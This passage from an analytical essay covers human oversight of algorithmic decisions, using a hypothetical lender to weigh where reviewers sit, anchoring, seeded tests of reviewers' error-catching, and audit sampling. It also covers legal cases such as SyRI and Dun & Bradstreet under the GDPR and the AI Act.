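Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, had already drawn a harsher conclusion from earlier research. He reviewed 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material about American risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Ten of the 14 concern criminal justice and child-welfare tools in the United States, so the counts are weak evidence about laws worldwide, but Green's argument doesn't depend on the counts.

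He claims that people cannot do what these policies expect. Even after training, they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He also claims that the policies cause harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to use.

Green's best example is State v. Loomis, a 2016 case about COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and bias but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it has no purpose if it is never allowed to change one.

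Oversight also shifts blame from the system to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the department disciplined the officers. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as merely a second opinion when people objected.

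The second claim is stronger. If a manager answers a question about error rates with "a person checks every case", oversight is already having the effect Green describes. The first claim is too broad. Allegheny County's staff did catch errors, and Green accepts that better design could improve the results. Much of his evidence also measures whether overrides made predictions more accurate, which is a poor test of whether a reviewer gave someone a fair hearing. But he is right that organisations adopt oversight without checking that it works, and to answer him, they have to justify each part of the overseer's job.

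### Where the person stands

The lender's five reviewers together have 600 hours, or 36,000 minutes, a month, so how closely they can examine each case depends largely on the stage at which they review it.

| Reviewers' position | Files a month | Minutes per file | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every decision | 10,000 | 3.6 | Little time to open documents |
| Before every refusal | 3,000 | 12 | Nobody checks approvals |
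| On flagged files only (example) | 1,300 | 28 | Mistakes without a flag go out unread |
| Supervising the whole process | Samples and totals | Depends on the sample | Most individual mistakes stay hidden |

Having a person review every file before a decision is made is the only arrangement that covers every applicant, and it gives the lender its best chance of staying outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But at 3.6 minutes a file, reviewers would struggle to compare a payslip with a bank statement, and a court could decide that their involvement was only symbolic.

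Checking only refusals focuses reviewers' time on the cases where applicants have the most to lose. But it also means the reviewer knows the model's output before she opens the file.

Reviewing only flagged files allows much more time for each, but someone has to design the flags. The EDPS warns organisations not to assume that a system will refer unusual cases to a reviewer, since many systems have no mechanism to do this. The simplest flags are fixed rules. For example, the lender could hold for review any file in which the declared income conflicts with the payslip or a required field is empty.

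Someone who supervises the whole process can notice patterns that aren't visible in any single file, such as a sudden rise in refusals after a software update. But supervising well is hard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Attention also fades when errors are rare, and skills fade without practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in Poland before and after doctors began to use AI. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed as well, but a lender whose staff never decide a loan application unaided should expect some loss of skill.

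The lender can combine more than one position. Baum and Laux distinguish real-time supervision, periodic review of past decisions, and limits that people set in advance. If the lender holds letters overnight and releases them after a check, that counts as real time because the reviewer can act before the refusal takes effect. When one person must both approve decisions and monitor the system, Baum and Laux recommend a second, independent overseer at a higher level. At the lender, reviewers could check refusals while someone outside their team studies the month's patterns, including the reviewers' overrides.

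### Sending people the uncertain cases

The model's own uncertainty can also serve as a flag. Sargeant and colleagues measure it by entropy. If the model estimates that an applicant will default with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

*H* is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it estimates a 50% chance of default. An organisation sets a limit and treats cases above it differently from the rest. With a limit of 0.9, the lender would flag applicants whose estimated risk is between about 32% and 68%.

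Under selective abstention, the software withholds its prediction in hard cases and the reviewer decides alone. This prevents anchoring, but it assumes that people do better than the model on these cases, an assumption Sargeant and colleagues say is often unwarranted. Under selective friction, the reviewer still sees the prediction, with a yellow flag prompting her to take more care. But many people find uncertainty hard to interpret, and the flag may slow her down without improving her decision.

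Entropy is also an awkward measure for a lender. If the lender refuses everyone whose risk of default exceeds 20%, an entropy limit of 0.9 flags only applicants well above that threshold. An applicant at 21%, whose refusal is a close call, has an entropy of only about 0.74 and isn't flagged. The lender would do better to flag applicants near its threshold. It should also flag applicants who resemble few past borrowers, because more documents might settle those cases. More documents won't help if the model is uncertain because repayment depends on luck.

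Such flags can fall unequally on groups, since models tend to be less certain about smaller ones. Suppose the lender's rule flags 800 of 8,000 applicants in group A (10%) and 500 of 2,000 in group B (25%). Group B makes up 20% of applicants but 38% of flagged files. Abstention would therefore delay group B disproportionately, which is why the method may be unlawful in the UK.

Research that Sargeant and colleagues cite found that withholding uncertain predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups, and can even make predictions less accurate for the group that already fares worst. A model's uncertainty estimates can also be wrong for one group. If that group's cases are flagged more often, the cause may be a fault that developers could fix, and sending the cases to reviewers would only hide it.

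Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction for legal reasons but did not test either method on reviewers. Before using friction, the lender should count flags by group and measure how long each group waits.

### What the reviewer sees

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to score benefit applications for risk. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not told why the scores were high. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so officials investigated people partly for being foreign, without being able to tell that they were doing so.

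The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay large sums, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only one cause. Officials also applied the law so strictly that a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and no change to the screen design would have corrected that.

Reasons alone aren't enough for a proper check either. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), says that the relevant information may go beyond what the software used. An algorithm may treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud where a person sees a misplaced comma. An empty address field may mean that the applicant's address is protected.

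The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recognises that more information has drawbacks. A phone call from an investigator can distress the recipient, and extra data can introduce prejudice or breach the limits on using special categories of data, such as health data. The lender could give reviewers the payslips, bank statements and recorded inputs side by side, and let them call an applicant about a specific discrepancy.

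### Whether explanations help

Developers often add an explanation to the score, such as a list of the factors that raised or lowered it. In several experiments, explanations made overseers perform worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. Other studies that Green reviews found that explanations increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that showing people a model's inner workings can make them less able to notice its errors.

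Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and that they work best when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have a reason to care about the result, such as money. This is probably because people check an answer when the explanation makes checking much easier than working out the answer themselves.

This also helps to reconcile the studies. The lender's reviewer can confirm "Income recorded as €1,400, from page 2 of the payslip" in seconds because she knows where to look. "Credit history: minus 12 points" gives her nothing to check, although it sounds informative. The antidepressant explanations were easy to read, but that didn't help clinicians see that the recommendation was wrong.

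Even a clear and accurate explanation may not change what people do. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so professionals using a generic model could see a double plus beside "male" and a double minus beside "female". The model still pushed their choices against women. If the Dutch officials had seen nationality among the reasons for a score, some might have objected, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that most would have. Developers should remove legally forbidden factors from the model so that they never reach the reviewer's screen.

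### When the reviewer sees the score

The reviewer can see the score first, see it only on request, or record her own provisional answer before the software reveals it. The last option is the best-supported remedy for anchoring. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs, which force people to think before accepting advice, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so the lender should expect complaints from its staff.

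A recorded first answer also shows how often the score changes a reviewer's mind, and in which direction. But a reviewer who answers first may still defer to the score, as an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens illustrates. A recruiter doubts a candidate's leadership after an interview, but the software has given the candidate a 9. Her doubt is hard to put into words, so she may go with the score. Asking for a short reason with the first answer gives her something specific to weigh against it.

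At the lender, hiding the score isn't enough, because every file in the reviewers' queue is a refusal. To make the first judgement independent, the lender would have to mix in approvals. If it added 300, reviewers would have 10.9 minutes a file, but they would still be right ten times out of eleven by always guessing "refused". With equal numbers of approvals and refusals, that guess would be right only half the time, but reviewers would have just six minutes a file. A sensible compromise is to run a mixed queue for a few days each month, which would also check some approvals that would otherwise never be reviewed.

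### What the reviewer may change

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

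In 2020 Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The lender can let a reviewer overturn a refusal alone, require a manager's approval, or have a second reviewer decide. Reviewers who can act alone are quick and clearly have authority. Requiring a manager's approval limits careless or prejudiced overrides, which are a real danger given how American judges have used their own power to override, but it makes confirming a refusal easier than overturning it. The approval requirement would also fail California's test for human involvement.

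A second reader avoids some of these problems. She can check the first reviewer's answer, which is simple to organise but anchors her on it, or she can judge the file without knowing that answer. Two independent readings of every refusal would cut the time for each reading from 12 minutes to six. If the lender limited second readings to the 300 most difficult files, those readings would take 60 hours at 12 minutes a file, and reviewers would still have almost 11 minutes for every first reading. Overrides could take effect at once, with a later check on a random sample of both overrides and confirmations.

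Reviewers with the authority to override a decision also need to know when to use it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted such guidance, and Green complains that policies require both consistent rules and individual discretion without specifying which should prevail. The lender can settle much of this in advance. In its manual, it might instruct reviewers to overturn a refusal if a recorded fact is wrong and correcting it would change the result, or if documents explain a missed payment, but not because an applicant seems trustworthy on the telephone.

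### How long the reviewer gets

The lender's budget allows twelve minutes per check, but a proper check may need longer. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' July announcement of its final guidance, warns that time pressure can affect the decision. To find out how long a check takes, the lender could time experienced reviewers as they check 50 refusals with no time limit.

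If reviewing a refusal takes 25 minutes on average, the 3,000 refusals would need 1,250 hours a month, which is the work of ten or eleven reviewers at 120 hours each. The lender has five. It could hire more, improve the data so that fewer files need correction, or check only some refusals by hand and accept that the others are solely automated decisions, which the EU allows only under an exception.

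The average also leaves out overheads. If training, breaks and questions to colleagues take a tenth of the 600 hours, each refusal gets 10.8 minutes. Some files also need more time than others. If 2,400 refusals are straightforward and take six minutes each, reviewers have 36 minutes for each of the other 600. Sorting files this way can save the lender a lot of time, provided that they aren't classed as straightforward because the model was confident. Otherwise, reviewers would spend the least time on the model's confident mistakes. Complete documents and matching income figures are a safer basis for sorting.

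### How managers train and judge reviewers

The EDPS recommends that training cover how the system works, what the overseer may do, which errors matter most, and examples of the system's failures. The examples are probably the most valuable, since research has found that people who encounter failures during training show less automation bias afterwards. According to Green, training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, even when instructors explicitly tell people to verify the output.

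Practice alone doesn't seem to teach people to catch bad recommendations. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

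Reviewers at the lender have a harder time learning from their decisions, because they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. They can still learn from cases with incorrect income figures, missing documents or successful complaints. The lender should send these cases back to the reviewer who handled them, and use them to train the others.

Poorly chosen targets can undermine reviewers' training. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but managers set targets that rewarded the number issued, and many staff processed them without a proper review. The lender's five reviewers would each have to check 30 files a day to get through 3,000 refusals in 20 working days, but making that number a target would have a similar effect.

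The rate of agreement with the system is no better as a target. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean the tool is good or the officers are inattentive. If managers ask for a lower rate, they will get more overrides, but not necessarily in the right cases.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible, but a month's data would be too little for the lender to base an appraisal on. Each reviewer handles about 400 refusals from group A and 200 from group B in a month. If she overturns 3% of the first and 1% of the second, that is only 12 files from group A and two from group B. A year's figures would be far more informative, as long as the lender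 assigns files at random. Until then, managers can learn more by rereading some of her files and asking how she reached her decisions.

### Who approves the arrangement

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the city council's consent before using surveillance technology.

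In Green's scheme, the person's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can mostly decide alone when the decision needs little discretion. An untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In cases between these two, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. On this view, a proven credit model might need only light supervision. The GDPR could still restrict its decisions, because Article 22 applies however accurate a system is.

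Requiring approval is an effective check only if withholding it can stop the system. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare pilot although the council of benefit recipients opposed it. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes building distrust into the institution, for example by rotating overseers, involving several people in decisions, publishing tests of their performance and letting affected people go to court. With rotation, however, the lender loses a reviewer's knowledge of the model's weak points when she moves on after a year.

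A private lender doesn't answer to a city council, but its board could apply the same rule by refusing to launch a model until managers produce evidence that the reviewers improve its decisions. If the evidence shows that they don't, the board should either abandon the model or have it improved. Keeping the reviewers to reassure customers and regulators would be what Green objects to.

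## Testing whether the oversight catches errors

A board that wants evidence before launch has to ask what share of wrong decisions the reviewers catch, and few organisations could answer. In a survey that the ICO cites, 67% of organisations using AI reported significant checking of its outputs, but that figure doesn't show how many mistakes they found.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether reviewers have had training and been warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, the auditor counts how many faulty outputs reviewers correct. Checklists are cheap, but the hypothetical lender could tick every item even if its reviewers caught nothing. Tests cost more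 and need people who can design experiments, whom small firms seldom employ.

### What the routine figures can show

The override rate, the share of refusals that reviewers overturn, is the easiest figure to collect. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the Dutch data protection authority suggested it as a starting point. A rate near zero is a bad sign if the model makes many mistakes, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate is not necessarily good. The lender would have to read the files to find out whether reviewers overturned the right refusals.

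A single rate for a whole process can also mix decisions that people reviewed carefully with decisions they didn't review at all. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidates' scores and answers but rejects low scorers with a click. An employer should calculate the rate separately for each band of scores.

The time a reviewer spends on each case is better evidence of a bad check than of a good one. A reviewer who confirms a refusal 20 seconds after opening a 14-page file has not read it, but one who takes 12 minutes may have been doing something else. Average times are even less useful, because a reviewer who spends two minutes on half her files and 22 minutes on the rest has the same average as one who spends 12 minutes on every file.

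Agreement between reviewers looks impressive even when it means little. If two reviewers each overturned 13% of refusals at random, they would still agree on 77% of files, mostly because both would confirm. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agreed on 90% of files, kappa would be 0.56, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But two reviewers who both trust the automated score too much will agree on the same mistakes.

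Override rates by group are easy to misread. In the earlier bias example, the lender's model wrongly refused 600 creditworthy applicants in group A and 450 in group B. Suppose reviewers treat both groups alike, catching 30% of the wrong refusals and overturning 4% of the right ones. They would overturn 11.8% of refusals in group A and 15.7% in group B, because a larger share of group B's refusals are wrong. A manager might mistake this gap for favouritism and press reviewers to overturn 13.1%, the overall rate, in each group. If reviewers still overturned 4% of the right refusals, they would catch 34% of the wrong ones in group A but only 24% in group B.

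Errors found later through complaints or corrected records are real errors, but their number depends on who complains. People may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. A rising count can mean that reviewers are getting worse or that the lender has made it easier to complain.

### A seeded test at the lender

None of these figures measures the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch. To measure it, the lender can run a seeded test, which privacy regulators recommended in 2025 as "secret shopping". The lender slips refusals it knows are wrong into the reviewers' queue and counts how many they overturn.

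Suppose the lender plants 60 such files over a month, 12 for each reviewer. In one, the payslip shows an income of €2,400 but the software has recorded €1,400. The reviewers catch 18, or 30%. With only 60 files, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 43%.

If reviewers catch 30% of the 1,050 wrong refusals from the bias example, they correct 315 and the other 735 stand. If they also overturn 4% of the 1,950 correct refusals (78), their override rate is 393 out of 3,000, or 13.1%. The table compares these reviewers with someone who overturns refusals at random at the same rate.

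| | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's reviewers | 315 of 1,050 | 78 of 1,950 | 13.1% |
| Overturning at random | 138 of 1,050 | 255 of 1,950 | 13.1% |

The reviewers catch more than twice as many mistakes as they would by chance, but the override rate is the same in both rows, so that rate alone is weak evidence that the oversight catches errors.

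To measure the 4%, the lender also has to plant refusals that it knows to be right, because a reviewer who overturned every refusal would catch all 60 errors. If reviewers overturned four out of 100 correct refusals, the interval would be about 2% to 10%.

The estimate of 315 corrected refusals is probably too high. The lender built its 60 test files around mistakes that a careful reader could find, but many of the 1,050 wrongly refused applicants would have repaid even though everything in their files suggested they wouldn't. If only 400 of those files contained some sign of the mistake, a 30% catch rate would correct 120 refusals. The lender could instead take old applications from people who borrowed and repaid, and show them to reviewers as refusals. That would test judgement as well as attention to detail, but these applicants once passed the model, so they may look safer than the people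 it refuses.

### How many planted files are enough

For a catch rate *p* and a margin of *d* either side, the lender needs roughly this many planted files:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

| Margin around a 30% catch rate | Planted files | Months at 60 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 81 | 2 |
| 5 percentage points | 323 | 6 |
| 3 percentage points | 897 | 15 |

The first test includes enough planted mistakes to establish that reviewers miss most of them, but not enough to compare groups. The lender would need about 330 planted files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 35% for group A and 25% for group B.

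The test also cannot rank individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches the errors in four of her 12 files has a catch rate of 33%, with a confidence interval from 14% to 61%.

### What airports and a software fault have revealed

Researchers have often planted wrong advice in experiments, as in the study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Published results from organisations that do this in their daily work are much harder to find, and it is unclear whether any lender, employer or welfare agency has released them. The closest programme is in airport security.

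Many airports use software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of a few per cent of real bags. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the X-ray again without the added image, so the test doesn't let a real weapon through. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who did well on planted images were also more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items.

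But scores on planted images were higher than in the covert tests, where screeners found 79% of the items. The planted-image scores also rose over four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. So the lender can use a seeded test to compare one year with the next, provided it keeps changing the files. It should still expect its reviewers to catch fewer real errors than planted ones.

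At the airport, it took about 100 planted images per screener to tell good screeners from poor ones with the minimum reliability that test designers accept. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability if a score has consequences for the person, and meeting it took 214 images on average. A reviewer at the lender who sees 12 planted cases a month would need about a year and a half to reach 214. The airport's figures may not apply exactly to the lender, since they depend on how much the screeners differ from one another.

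Allegheny County accidentally ran something like a seeded test when the fault in its child-welfare tool gave staff wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares the scores staff saw with those the tool should have shown. The tool labelled the highest-scoring cases as mandatory to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

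So staff did distinguish between right and wrong labels, but not by much. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The "right" score was only a prediction, so some overrides that went against it may have been sensible.

### Planting files without harming anyone

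No organisation should deliberately cause a fault like the county's, which affected real families. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The agency wants this mode available only in test environments, because using it live could lead to real errors. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with misleading information as an option and doesn't limit it to test environments.

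Reviewers in a test environment know that someone is watching them, so their score there is probably the best they can do. A test in the live queue is more realistic. I think the lender can run one safely if it follows four rules:

- It never alters a real person's application. It plants invented applicants, or copies of old files without names and other identifying details.
- Its software blocks letters, payments and credit-agency searches for planted files.
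- It keeps planted files out of its statistics and out of the data it uses to build models.
- It adds staff time for them. At 12 minutes each, 60 files take 12 hours, and real applicants would otherwise wait longer.

The lender should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, without revealing which files are planted, and show them afterwards what they missed.

Planted files also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of them contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for these flaws instead of the weapons. At the lender, reviewers might recognise planted files because the payslips share a template or the files always arrive on a Monday. After each round, the lender can ask reviewers which files they thought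 were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the catch rate doesn't show how well they catch real errors.

Planting errors also makes reviewers more alert if real errors are rare, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom occur. The lender's model gets 35% of its refusals wrong, so 60 more errors hardly matter. If a better model made only 60 mistakes a month, the test would double the number of errors. Airports count the extra alertness as a benefit, but it would lead the lender to overestimate how well reviewers do when there is no test.

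### Sampling decisions that nobody can check in time

When nobody can check every decision in advance, an organisation can re-examine a random sample afterwards. If a share *q* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one wrong decision is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample with a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
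| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An auditor who finds no mistakes in 299 decisions can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. The lender makes 10,000 decisions a month, so up to 100 people a month could still get a wrong one. The table's figures hold only if the auditor recognises every mistake in the sample. An auditor who notices only half of them needs about twice as many files, so it is worth planting a few known errors in the audit to see how many the auditor catches.

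Random samples are poor at finding faults that affect a small group. Suppose the software misreads incomes in foreign currencies, which leads to 40 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants with such incomes. A random sample of 300 from all 10,000 decisions has about a 30% chance of missing all 40. If the lender drew 15 files from those 200 applicants, it would have a 97% chance of including at least one wrong decision. The lender should therefore add to the random sample small samples from groups where it suspects trouble, such as applicants with unusual careers. When an auditor finds a fault, the lender has to search all its decisions for the same fault.

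Daily totals give a faster warning. Over 20 working days, the lender makes about 500 decisions a day and refuses about 150 of them. Chance alone would rarely change the number of refusals by more than 20, so if there are 190 in a day, the lender has reason to hold the letters and look for a fault. Daily totals can't reveal errors that have been there from the start.

### Standards for testing oversight

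Official testing methods are mostly still drafts. The draft European standard on human oversight, published by Germany's standards body as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), contains a clause called "Testing for automation bias". That would go further than the AI Act, but the clause is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to specify sample sizes or pass marks. According to DIN, the public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026. The scope published by the British standards body, as BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, mainly covers organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a lender that buys its model may find little in the standard about running its own tests.

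A related draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), an international draft, is for organisations of every type but sets no requirements. Comments on it closed in February 2026, and it is unclear whether a final version has been published.

Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications an organisation devises afterwards. The lender can guard against this by setting its own pass mark before the test. The ICO expects a written test plan with the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

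### What to record and how to use it

For every case, the lender should record:

- the version of the model, and the score and reasons on the reviewer's screen;
- which documents she opened, and when;
- her provisional answer, if she gave one before seeing the score;
- her final decision and the reason for it, whether she confirmed or overturned the refusal.

AESIA likewise recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. Researchers could study the fault in Allegheny County only because they had the scores that staff saw, which nobody could have reconstructed later. The records also let the lender flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO wanted organisations to flag such reviewers in their regular risk reports, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely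 automated decision making* (2019). The list of planted files belongs in a separate place that reviewers can't open.

The lender should include the results in its impact assessment. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether AI agents are ready for use, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. Under that approach, the lender would have to do more than state that "a reviewer checks every refusal". It would have to report that reviewers caught 30% of planted errors, give the interval, and explain what it will do for applicants affected by the errors reviewers miss.

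The missed files show what reviewers need to learn. If reviewers caught most of the wrong incomes but few of the missing documents, the lender can train them to spot missing documents or have the software flag these. Using overrides to retrain the model is riskier. In the example, 78 of the 393 overrides (20%) were mistakes, and a model retrained on the overrides would learn to repeat those mistakes. The ICO warns that reviewers can introduce errors into a system in this way and advises organisations to have a process for re-examining reviewers' decisions.

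Langer and colleagues don't specify how often to repeat a test, but they mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. Reviewers' behavior can also change without either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Planting about 15 files a week would let the lender notice a large change within a few months.

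The board also has to decide in advance which result would make it stop using the system. Suppose it requires a catch rate of at least 60%. A result of 18 out of 60 clearly fails, because the top of the interval is only 43%. With 33 out of 60, the interval would run from 42% to 67%, which includes the 60% threshold, so the lender would need to plant more files before deciding. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as returning to manual decisions while developers fix the fault. Manual decisions would take more than three times the hours the lender's reviewers have. It would have to arrange extra staff beforehand or take fewer applications, and managers who have planned for neither will be tempted to keep a failing system running.

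## Explaining decisions and answering challenges

After its reviewers' checks, the hypothetical lender would still send out 735 wrongful refusals a month. The applicant is then usually the only person with a reason to look for the mistake. She can find it only if she knows which facts the lender used and how they led to the refusal, and she needs someone with the power to reopen the case.

### Why people can't tell how a system decided

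*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) lists three common causes of opacity: trade or state secrecy, most people's lack of technical knowledge, and the fact that even a system's developers may not know how it will behave with new data.

Each cause needs its own remedy. When an organisation chooses to keep information secret, a court can order it to disclose that information. An applicant who can't read a formula also needs an explanation in plain language. If a model combines hundreds of facts in ways its own developers can't follow, nobody can explain its decisions accurately. The lender then has to use a simpler model, or a second program that estimates which facts mattered, and that estimate may be wrong.

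Organisations often blame complexity when they fail to explain an automated decision, which lets them avoid responsibility. In the best-known European case, the government refused to reveal how its system worked even though it said the system was simple.

### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It linked up to 17 categories of data from several public bodies. According to the government, the system was a simple decision tree. A person received points for each risk indicator, and anyone above a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts then removed false hits and submitted a risk report on the people who remained.

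The government kept the indicators secret because people might change their behaviour to avoid them. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had used their data or that a report on them existed, although a report could stay on file for two years.

The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on 5 February that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such measures. But they could not check whether the government had described SyRI correctly, whether its indicators were valid, or whether it linked people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background. They took the risk of such bias seriously, partly because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Review by analysts did not reassure them, because the government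 also kept secret how the analysts made the final selection.

The judges objected both to SyRI's opacity and to the lack of an independent body to examine beforehand whether a project needed so much data. They left open whether SyRI breached Article 22 of the GDPR. The organisations that sued won the case, but they did not learn how SyRI scored people because the judges refused to order the government to disclose the risk models.

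Under the Hague District Court's SyRI judgment, some secrecy may be acceptable if other legal safeguards make up for the lack of transparency. A fraud agency might therefore keep its indicators from the public if an independent body could examine them, but SyRI had no such arrangement.

### What the GDPR requires an organisation to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this covers both a general description of the system and an explanation of the individual result, settling years of disagreement among lawyers over which one it meant.

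A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the agency sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal impossible to understand. The agency refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

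The judges held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must provide the explanation even if the system is complex.

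The words "actually applied" are the most useful part of the ruling for applicants, because an organisation can't satisfy them by describing how its model is supposed to work. If the Vienna court found that the real assessment differed from the one the agency had disclosed, the agency would have to explain the difference.

A company can no longer decide for itself that a trade secret outweighs the request. It must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The ruling also bars national laws that, like Austria's, exclude access as a rule wherever a trade secret is at stake. This is a clear improvement on SCHUFA's practice of withholding the weights on its own authority, but an applicant still needs a regulator or judge if the company refuses. The woman in Vienna, whose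 case began over a €10 phone contract, won a ruling against the agency in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later.

The lender can avoid most such disputes because an applicant rarely needs the exact weights to see what went wrong. It has one month to answer a request and can extend that by two months if the request is complex.

### Explanations under the AI Act

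Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this information only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If a reviewer had really studied the refusal, the applicant might have no right to learn how the score came about.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills much of this gap. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, even if a person made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not apply to systems for critical infrastructure or where other EU law already provides the same right.

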